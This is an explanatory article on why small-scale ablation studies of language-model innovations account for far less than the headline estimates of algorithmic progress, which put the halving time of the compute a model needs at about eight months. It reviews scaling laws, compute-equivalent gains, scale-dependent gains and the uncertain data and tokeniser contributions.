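# Why the measured gains from individual innovations fall short of the headline rate of algorithmic progress in language models

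## How algorithmic progress is measured, and where the two measurements disagree

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. During training, it processes a huge amount of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make them slightly more accurate. In 2012 the leading language models were small recurrent networks that had trouble producing a coherent sentence, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Models have improved since then partly because developers use vastly more computation to train them, and partly because developers have found better ways to use that computation. The improvement from better methods is usually called algorithmic progress.

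Researchers have tried to measure algorithmic progress in two ways. One is to fit a statistical model to the dates, sizes and test results of hundreds of past language models, separating the effect of time from the effect of scale. The other is to take the innovations of the period, switch them off one at a time in a small model, and measure how much each contributed. Although both methods cover about the same decade, their estimates differ by a factor of more than 200.

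### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that, for each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Chinchilla, the model introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which required about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

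Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in held-out text, which the model did not see in training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is easier to picture. A loss of 5.3 gives a perplexity of about 200, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

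No model can reach a loss of zero, because people's writing is not fully predictable. Many different words could sensibly follow "she opened the door and saw a", so even a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among them. The loss that would remain for such a predictor is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from how the loss flattens out as models grow. Their estimates depend on the text. Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at 1.69, while Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use 1.9 for a different collection of web pages.

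The rest of the loss shrinks with training compute in a remarkably regular way:

L = E + A·C^(-α)

Here L is the loss, E the irreducible loss and C the training compute. The constant A sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast the reducible part of the loss falls as compute grows. The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues start from a longer law with one term for the number of parameters and another for the number of tokens, each with its own exponent (0.34 and 0.28 in their fit). When the developer splits the compute optimally, both terms shrink as the same power of compute, and the two exponents combine into α = 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

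These exponents are small. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, measured an exponent of 0.093 for modern models at small scale. At that rate, doubling the training compute cuts the reducible loss by only about 6%, and halving the reducible loss takes some 1,700 times as much compute. So a new method that cuts the loss by a few per cent may lower it as much as doubling the compute would. For the same reason, a small error in measuring the loss becomes a large error when converted into compute.

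### The compute-equivalent gain

Nearly everything in this field relies on that conversion. Suppose an old method needs 6 units of compute to reach a certain loss, and a new method needs 2. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 6 divided by 2, or 3. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made this kind of comparison for image recognition and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the landmark model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

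*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to express an improvement as a gain in compute. Researchers train one model the old way with compute C and another with the improvement and the same C. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the improved result, and divide it by C. The paper applies this method to improvements that developers add after the main training, such as access to a web browser. It uses compute as a common measure because there is no obvious way to compare ten per cent more accuracy on a mathematics test with ten per cent lower perplexity. Both models must be trained as efficiently as their methods allow, or part of the measured gain will come from fixing a badly tuned baseline. The estimate of C′ often comes from a fitted curve, because few people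 will pay to train a large model with an outdated method.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, defines effective compute as the efficiency gain multiplied by the actual training compute. A developer with 10 units of compute and a method with a gain of 3 has 30 units of effective compute, meaning that the old method would have needed 30 units to do as well. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the gain a "compute multiplier" and expresses it in dollars. With a multiplier of 2, a model that cost $10 million to train can now be matched for $5 million. Amodei adds that companies spend the saving on a stronger model.

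A statement of an algorithmic gain has to specify the reference algorithm, which is the older method in the comparison (such as the LSTM or the 2017 Transformer), as well as the test and the level of performance. The choice of level can matter a lot. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reproduces image recognition data in which the time it takes for the required compute to halve varies by up to a factor of ten, depending on the level chosen.

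Published rates also differ in which costs they cover. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The last is for the cost of running finished models rather than training them, so it does not independently confirm the other two.

### Constant gains and gains that grow

In the example with 6 units and 2, the gain is 3 when the old method uses 6 units of compute, but it could be different at 6,000. Gundlach and colleagues therefore distinguish the gain at one compute level, which is a single number, from the gain as a function of compute, f(C). They define f(C) so that the new method with compute C/f(C) does exactly as well as the old method with compute C.

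The scaling law can be drawn as a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and reducible loss on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. The law is then a straight line that slopes downwards, and the exponent α is its steepness. The line for a new method lies to the left of the line for the old one, and the horizontal distance between them at a given loss gives the compute-equivalent gain.

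If the lines are parallel, that distance is the same everywhere, and the gain is scale-invariant. If the new method's line is steeper, the lines move apart as compute grows, and the gain is scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method with a 2x gain at 10^15 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOP, the gain would still be 2x if it were scale-invariant, but might have reached 1,000x if it were scale-dependent.

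A modest difference in slope is enough to raise the gain from 2 to 1,000. Setting the two scaling laws equal and solving for compute gives a gain proportional to C^(1 − α_old/α_new), which is constant when the exponents are equal. For Forethought's hypothetical method to produce this rise, the old exponent has to be about 27% smaller than the new one.

If the two lines have exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, a test at the point where they cross would find no gain. With 100,000 times as much compute the gain would be 10, and with ten billion times as much it would be 100, without any further innovation.

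*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* leaves open whether the extra compute that old algorithms need to match new ones is the same multiple as the compute that new algorithms save in matching old ones. The two multiples are equal when the lines are parallel, but they differ for the pair with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10. At ten billion times the crossing point, the new method can match an old-method run with 100 times less compute, but the old method would need about 316 times more compute to match a new-method run of that size. If the old method stops improving with more compute, no budget lets it match the new one, and the gain has no finite value.

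### Ablations, and why gains should multiply

An ablation is an experiment that removes or swaps one component of a model or training recipe and measures how much worse the result performs. For example, a researcher might take an up-to-date model, replace its optimiser with one used some years earlier, retrain it, and compare how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss. The ratio is the newer optimiser's compute-equivalent gain at that loss and in that model. Because each swap requires retraining from scratch, researchers tend to use small models.

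The conventional way to estimate the total gain from several innovations is to multiply their individual gains. Suppose the old method needs 6 units of compute, one innovation has a gain of 2, and another has a gain of 3. The first reduces the requirement to 3 units and the second reduces it to 1, for a total gain of 6. This calculation assumes that the gain of 3 is constant, meaning it is as large for a run of 3 units as for a run of 6, and independent, meaning it is as large with the other innovation as without it. Where both assumptions hold, a few small improvements can multiply to a large total. Amodei reports that AI companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. Ten multipliers of 1.2 give a total gain of about 6.

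The innovations include both components of this kind and whole architectures. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is the recurrent neural network that was the standard language model before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, using learned gates to control what it keeps and drops.

The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token directly to all the tokens before it, rather than keeping a running memory. It can process all the tokens in a training passage at once, and most language models since have used it.

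A mixture of experts is a Transformer that replaces a single larger sub-network with many parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore be very large while the compute per token stays low. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* describes a design in which each token uses 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share.

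### The size of the gap

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used statistical methods in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, which compounds to a gain of around 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead. The innovations they tested in small models gave a combined gain of less than 10 times. When they added other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested, the total was still less than 100 times.

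Because gains multiply, the fair way to compare these figures is to count doublings. A gain of 22,000 is a little over fourteen doublings, and a gain of 100 is between six and seven, so the tests account for less than half of the progress even on this scale, which makes the gap look smaller. The remaining gap is a factor of at least 220. About thirty more of Amodei's small multipliers would close this gap if they were all constant and independent.

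The two measurements do not cover quite the same thing, however. A statistical fit to past models takes in everything that changed from one year to the next, including the training text, and it does so over a period in which training runs grew enormously. An ablation isolates one chosen component at one small scale. Researchers have offered five explanations for the gap:

- Some gains grow with training compute, and tests on small models catch them while they are still small.
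- Innovations interact, so that gains measured one at a time do not multiply to the true total.
- Training data has improved, which raises the headline rate but does not show up in tests that hold the data fixed.
- The statistical method, or the choice of baseline, inflates the headline rate.
- The tests leave out improvements that made a real difference.

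## How the headline rate was estimated

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly. They can find out when a language model was released, roughly how much compute its training used and how well it performed, and they attribute to better methods any improvement that extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output left after accounting for growth in labour and capital. The estimate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on how much of the improvement researchers attribute to compute.

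### The models and the tests

Ho and colleagues gathered perplexities for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, using about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 come from Wikipedia and share a test set, while Penn Treebank is an older collection of English text. They also needed each model's publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. All of these were available for about 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023.

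Models from the same paper tend to share methods, so counting them all would make the result look more certain than it is. The main analysis therefore uses at most three models per paper, which removes about 50 more models. Most of the models are small by recent standards. Of those with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while Chinchilla used about 60 times the top of that range.

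### Adding the calendar to the scaling law

The starting point is the longer scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Ho and colleagues then suppose that better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really has. They let these "effective" quantities grow exponentially with the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀. The law becomes

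L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(-α_year·(Y - Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(-β_year·(Y - Y₀))

In this formula, the loss can fall because developers use more parameters and text, or because time passes. The exponents α and β give the effect of scale, and α_year and β_year give the effect of time. Fitting the formula to the data yields all four, and their ratios convert time into an equivalent increase in scale.

Take the parameter term. Doubling N multiplies it by 2^(-α), and waiting t years multiplies it by e^(-α_year·t). The two effects are equal when

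t = (α/α_year) × ln 2

This is the time that better methods take to double the effective number of parameters. The same calculation with β and β_year gives the doubling time for effective text. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two growth rates add up:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Here T_N, T_D and T_C are the doubling times for effective parameters, effective text and effective compute. When effective compute doubles, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves.

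In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, the coefficients α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004 imply that effective parameters take nearly 12 years to double. With β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036, effective text doubles in about 9.2 months. Together, these give a doubling time of 8.7 months for effective compute. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamplings of the data and reported a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute requirement shrinks about 2.7-fold each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes a range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study, which matches this interval.

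The data are too weak to show that almost all the progress came from getting more out of each token of text, as these coefficients imply. Neither α_year nor β_year differs significantly from zero on its own. In the resampled fits, one tends to be high when the other is low, and only their combined effect is reliably positive.

Ho and colleagues chose the formula from about 90 candidates by leaving out one language model at a time and checking how well each candidate, fitted to the rest, predicted the omitted model's result. The chosen version explains about 91% of the variation in the left-out results. It omits the irreducible loss E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data, and they report that including it hardly changes the estimate. It also keeps α and β the same in every year, although versions with changing exponents predicted almost as well. Fixing the exponents builds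 into the headline rate the assumption that all gains are scale-invariant.

As a rougher check, the paper looks for later models that matched an older model's perplexity with less compute. This gave halving times of 5.9 to 14.9 months, depending on the older model. The spread is wide partly because few models qualify for each comparison.

### From eight months to 22,000 times

Later in 2024, Ho and colleagues presented a revised version at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The preferred formula now gave a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the results of many formulas gave 7.5 months, which the abstract rounds to "approximately every 8 months", with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months.

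The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation from the pooled rate. The nine years (108 months) from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings of 7.5 months each, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Both versions of the paper start the count in 2014, the year of the earliest model in the data with known training compute. Gundlach and colleagues instead date the gain to 2012–2023, which would imply a slower halving time of about nine months.

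Compounding over nine years makes the total extremely sensitive to the halving time:

| Halving time | Where it comes from | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | slow end of the March 2024 interval | about 190 times |
| 8.4 months | March 2024 estimate | about 7,400 times |
| 7.5 months | NeurIPS version, pooled | about 22,000 times |
| 6.1 months | NeurIPS version, preferred formula | about 210,000 times |
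| 4.5 months | fast end of the March 2024 interval | about 17 million times |

At the slow end of the March interval, the gain would be only about twice the 100-fold upper limit that Gundlach and colleagues put on the gain in small-scale tests. At the slow end of the pooled interval, 22 months, the gain would be about 30-fold, and there might be no gap. The central estimates make a large gap much more likely than no gap, but its size is very uncertain.

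### What Ho and colleagues warn about

Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. No newer model in the data matches an older one while using 22,000 times less compute, or even 10,000 times less. They note that such a pair is unlikely to exist, because early researchers probably didn't train models with very large amounts of compute. The 22,000-fold gain therefore compares modern training runs with enormous runs of 2014-style models that nobody carried out.

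Ho and colleagues also warn that the extrapolation ignores how gains depend on scale. Some older techniques may stop helping as models grow, some recent ones may do little or nothing in small models, and LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scale. The paper calculates the gain at several scales for Chinchilla's recipe for dividing compute between parameters and text. In the NeurIPS version, the recipe is worth 1.25 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 1.6 times for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Ho and colleagues therefore say they have not shown that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones by applying every modern technique.

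The formula also counts training tokens but doesn't measure their quality. If developers in 2022 trained on cleaner or more relevant text than developers in 2016, their models would look as if they had seen more text, and the fit would attribute the difference to the passage of time. The paper mentions that when researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a GPT-3-style model, keeping the total amount fixed, its perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59. The paper estimates that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, so this change of data was equivalent to nearly four years of algorithmic progress.

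Changes in how researchers run the tests can have a similar effect. Changing the tokenisation from whole words to pieces of words cut one LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. Ho and colleagues calculate that longer context windows, which let a model see more of the preceding text, could account for a loss reduction 10–60% as large as the one they attribute to algorithms. They doubt that testing practices changed enough from year to year to overturn the result. The March version offers some support for this on tokenisation, since allowing for vocabulary size moved the halving time only from 8.4 to 8.0 months. The context-length figure is harder to dismiss, though the ability to use long contexts could also count as algorithmic progress.

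Training compute grew as methods improved, so the data contain few models using old methods at large scale or modern methods at very small scale. This makes it hard to separate the effects of time and compute, and the choice of which models to publish may bias the result further.

### The Transformer's share

The method is poorly suited to judging single innovations, but Ho and colleagues made an exception for the Transformer. They added a factor to the formula that lowers the loss of the 103 Transformers in the data and leaves the loss of the other 127 models, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM, unchanged. In the March version, the Transformer's reducible loss was 4.6% lower for the same number of parameters and tokens. Loss falls so slowly with compute that an older architecture would need 7.2 times as much compute to match it (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). In the NeurIPS version,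 the estimate is 9.6 times (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5).

The gain is 7.2 at 10^25 FLOP and 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP. This similarity is weak evidence that the Transformer's advantage is the same at every scale, because the added factor cuts the loss by the same percentage at every model size. The gain also depends on the test used. On a translation task, Hernandez and Brown found that a Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from 2014.

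A 7.2-fold gain is about a fifth of the total when counted in doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the headline rate. All other changes between 2014 and 2023 would together have to account for the remaining factor of about 3,000.

### Later estimates from benchmark scores

The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later studies cover a more recent period and mostly replace loss with scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as answering science questions or writing code. Those scores also reflect some of the gains from post-training, the further training that developers use to make a model follow instructions or reason through problems, so the newer estimates measure a broader kind of progress.

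*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It isolated the effect of compute using three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained on the same recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Among the most capable models of their time, the part of capability that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 units a year. That yearly gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

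This estimate depends heavily on a dozen Llama models. The first two generations imply gains of 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20x, and the intervals for the three generations range from 1x to 50x. The calculation also assumes that gains do not depend on scale, because there was too little data to test this.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made a similar calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and got about 3.5 times a year. They measured performance by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. They estimated how steeply the time horizon rises with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and attributed the remaining historical growth to algorithms. For many of these models, they inferred the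 time horizon from benchmark scores instead of measuring it. Epoch AI lists their result as 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40.

Epoch AI's list also includes a much higher estimate that Aaron Scher made in 2025. For a given level of benchmark performance, Scher found the models that reached it with successively less compute and measured how fast the compute required fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction a year. Scher's overall judgement was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. This approach needs fewer assumptions about how compute affects performance, but each trend is based on only a handful of models, and at one level the estimate was 30,000-fold a year.

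Scher's method tracks how quickly the least compute used to match an earlier model's capability falls, which can be much faster than methods improve on average. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a large difference between the two rates in one set of 809 models, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the smallest training run that reached a score of 15% shrank 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The 7.5-fold figure excludes each developer's own advantages, while the other two include them, along with any peculiarities of the record-setting models.

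The paper's coefficients imply that nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain had arrived by the first half of 2024, with no further shared gain afterwards. They also imply a gain of about 50-fold among the larger models of major developers and less than 2-fold among the smaller ones. Gains that grew with scale would produce this pattern, but each group has only 61 models, and the estimate for the smaller ones is very imprecise.

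Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, reviewed most of this evidence in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His best guess, counting all stages of training, was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He acknowledged that this estimate was loose and might change from one day to the next. The policy paper *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the range of published estimates as 3× to 60× a year.

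| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss | about 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%); 1.5 to 64 on updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 across Llama generations |
| Scher, 2025, listed by Epoch AI | index of benchmarks | 16 times (median); 20 times (judgement) | 2 to 200 (80%, for the judgement) |
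| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | time horizon | about 3.5 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | MMLU-Pro | about 3.5 times, shared progress only | none for the yearly rate |
| Anson Ho, 2026, for Epoch AI | judgement from several measures | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Applying the higher recent rates to the whole decade would be a mistake, because a tenfold gain every year for nine years would compound to a billion-fold. Ho points out that even the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, would imply a million-fold gain, and he finds it hard to see how changes in architecture and training algorithms could account for that. The 2024 estimate is the most suitable for comparison with small-scale ablations, since both measure loss and concern pre-training.

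### Training efficiency and the price of use

The price of using a model is also falling, but this is a separate trend. Training compute is a one-off cost, whereas users pay for each token the finished model reads or writes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of the price of reaching a fixed score on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Cheaper hardware reduced the price by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and better algorithms reduced it by a factor of about 3 a year among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

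This figure is close to the pre-training rate, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats as agreement between the two measurements, but the two can move in opposite directions. A developer who trains a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal under the scaling law will use more compute to reach a given loss, but the resulting model will be cheaper to run. A reasoning model may score higher for the same pre-training compute, yet cost more per question because it writes out long reasoning before it answers.

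## What small-scale ablations add up to

To measure innovations directly, Gundlach and colleagues took a small, up-to-date Transformer, put older components back one at a time, and recorded how much more compute each older version needed. They first posted their results in November 2025 and later revised some of them. In the latest version, the innovations they tested together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 relative to an LSTM. Including other researchers' estimates for innovations they did not test raises the factor to about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than the headline figure of 22,000.

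### The test model

The model has 3.6 million parameters and is trained on C4, a large collection of filtered web pages. Each run uses about 72 million tokens, or 20 per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. A run takes roughly 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. Most of the models that Ho and colleagues used to estimate the headline rate were trained with at least 250 times as much compute.

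An older component may work best with a different learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's adjustments. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained every variant at three learning rates, and tried more extreme values when the best of the three was not the default. They compared the variants at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

### What each component is worth

Each layer of a Transformer passes its numbers through an activation function, a simple curve that lets the network learn more than straight-line relationships. GeLU, an older choice, lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. SwiGLU multiplies two learned signals so that one controls how much of the other gets through. Its gain over GeLU is 1.17 after counting the extra parameters it needs.

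Attention does not account for word order unless the model also receives information about position. The 2017 Transformer added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token. Rotary encoding instead takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the comparison reflects how far apart two tokens are. Its gain over the sine and cosine pattern is 1.44.

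Normalisation rescales the numbers in the network to keep them in a workable range. The original Transformer normalised after each processing step, while later models normalise before it. This change produced the largest gain in the tests, 1.87. Replacing the original type of normalisation, LayerNorm, with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average, produced a gain of only 1.09.

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), applies the same learning rate to every parameter. AdamW adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments to its recent history, and its gain over SGD is 1.67. Adam, the slightly older version, did about as well. Learning-rate schedules raise the rate at the start of training and lower it later. The choice of schedule hardly mattered, with less than a 5% difference between the three that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

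These gains are small compared with the headline rate. The largest, from normalising before each step, equals about seven months of progress at that rate, and the gain from SwiGLU equals less than two months.

The optimiser figure probably understates how much AdamW helps large models. Gundlach and colleagues ran SGD with settings that another study had found to work well for it, including a batch size of 64. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD at batch sizes above 128, and developers of large models use much bigger batches than that.

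### Similar tests on larger models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues ran similar experiments on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They used nanoGPT, a compact public version of GPT-2, and trained each model for 50,000 steps on web text. They added one technique at a time to a plain baseline and counted the steps each new version needed to match the baseline's final loss.

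Josephson (2025) writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that he and his co-authors looked for techniques that kept reappearing across model families, then chose the ones they had the resources to implement, which ruled out a full mixture of experts.

| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
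| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Rotary encoding allows the most direct comparison. Gundlach and colleagues contrast their 1.44 with a figure of 1.7 from Sanderson and colleagues, but the 1.7 is a rough estimate from the sizes of two published models. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments gave 1.87 and 1.35, one on each side of 1.44. The LayerNorm results can't be compared this way because Sanderson and colleagues tested adding LayerNorm rather than moving it.

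FlashAttention gives an idea of how noisy these measurements are. It does the same calculation as ordinary attention but moves less data in and out of the chip's slower memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain should be exactly 1. The measured gain for the smaller model was 1.06, which suggests that differences of a few per cent mean little.

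LayerNorm and rotary encoding both helped less in the larger model. If that pattern continued at larger scales, tests on tiny models would overstate the value of these techniques, and the real gains would fall even further short of the headline rate. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both training runs stopped well short of the roughly 600,000 steps that full nanoGPT training takes.

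The last two techniques in the table, multi-query attention and sparse attention, made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one about level with the baseline. Multi-query attention saves memory when people use the finished model, and sparse attention lets each token look at only some of the earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that both techniques need scale to be useful. But the figures for the larger model are inconsistent with the losses in the same paper. With either technique, the larger model finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition means a gain above 1.

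### From 7.9 to 76

The component tests cover changes within the Transformer. To include the switch from the LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM and found that the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3. This measured gain from all the changes combined is well below the 21.7 times that comes from multiplying the separate gains.

The 7.9 comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. The individual training runs give 5.9, and the first version of the paper gave 6.28. The 7.9 also seems to leave out the gain from AdamW, because the LSTM in the comparison already uses it. Multiplying by AdamW's 1.67 would raise it to about 13, but that may not be justified, since the 1.67 applies to a Transformer and most of the best LSTMs of the period used SGD or another optimiser instead of Adam.

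For three further innovations, Gundlach and colleagues turned to the literature:

| Innovation | Gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything tested, relative to an LSTM | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | 16 |
| Better training data | 3 | 47 |
| Better tokenisers | 1.6 | 76 |

Dividing 22,000 by 76 gives the gap of about 290.

The estimated gain of 2 for mixture of experts has the most support, though the studies behind it disagree. One, on image models, found a gain of slightly less than 2. Another found substantially less, and a third found more but did not hold compute equal. Sanderson and colleagues give a range of 7 to 11. The lower number comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times faster than an ordinary model with the same compute per step. The higher number comes from comparing the chip hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ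 in many other ways. Forethought also considers 2 too low, arguing that the gain grows with scale.

The data figure is less certain. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on different selections of web text, keeping the training recipe fixed at each size. Gundlach and colleagues concluded from the results that most common web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. Those datasets are fairly recent, so the improvement since 2014 may be different. Li and colleagues report that a model trained on their best dataset performed about as well as Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute, but the two models differ in more than their data.

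Li and colleagues' results also differ from the ablations in scale and measure. They judged datasets by accuracy on tasks such as answering questions, and even their smallest runs used more than 10,000 times the compute of the ablations. They found that the ranking of datasets stayed much the same from small models to large ones, but the size of the gains could still change with scale.

The tokeniser figure is the weakest. *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2023) compared 24 tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, by training a 2.6-billion-parameter model with each. Training on German documents took up to 68% more compute with an English tokeniser than with a multilingual one, mainly because the English tokeniser broke German words into more pieces. For English documents, the paper found only a marginal difference. The 68% therefore measures the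 effect of using a tokeniser made for the wrong language, not how much tokenisers improved over the decade. For English text, the right figure could be close to 1. It could also be higher than 1.6, since early language models split text into whole words or single characters.

Gundlach and colleagues leave the data and tokeniser figures out of their main totals because they consider both too uncertain. With only mixture of experts added, the total gain is about 16-fold and the gap widens to about 1,400-fold.

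### How far to trust the tests

A loss of 5.3 is an easy target. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, at which a model has probably learned little beyond which words are common and which tend to follow one another. Sanderson and colleagues' small baseline models reached losses of 3.8 and 3.5 on similar text. An innovation that helps a model follow an argument or remember a name would probably have little measurable benefit at a loss of 5.3.

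The model's small size adds to this problem. The table of vectors for the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary probably takes up about nine-tenths of its 3.6 million parameters, leaving only a few hundred thousand for the layers that contain most of the components under test.

The model also processes only 128 tokens at a time, roughly a paragraph. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on the length of the text. Short passages probably also make the LSTM look better than longer ones would, because its running memory has less to hold.

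Developers adopted some of these changes for reasons other than efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues point out that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules make training more stable and reliable, though they save little compute in a small model that already trains without trouble. Training a large model can fail altogether without such measures, in which case their benefit can't be expressed as a finite compute saving.

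The LSTM in the comparison is probably better than the ones researchers trained in 2014. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate as carefully as the Transformer's and trained it on plenty of modern web text. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. In a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM, this lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. That improvement is equivalent to using more than four times the compute, assuming the exponent of about 0.09 that they measured for modern Transformers, and is larger than the gain from any single component in the ablations. If part of the decade's progress came from better training practices like these, a comparison with a well-trained LSTM won't include it.

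Tuning could also have skewed the results the other way. Researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers at different sizes and much less time on LSTMs, so a more thorough search might find settings that improve the LSTM's performance. In that case the true gain would be smaller than 7.9 and the gap larger than 290.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a check at a more demanding loss. Entrants compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on a fixed dataset. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that their improvements amount to a gain of about 1.6 times per year from 2019 to 2026. Nine years at that rate would give a gain of about 70 times, again far below 22,000.

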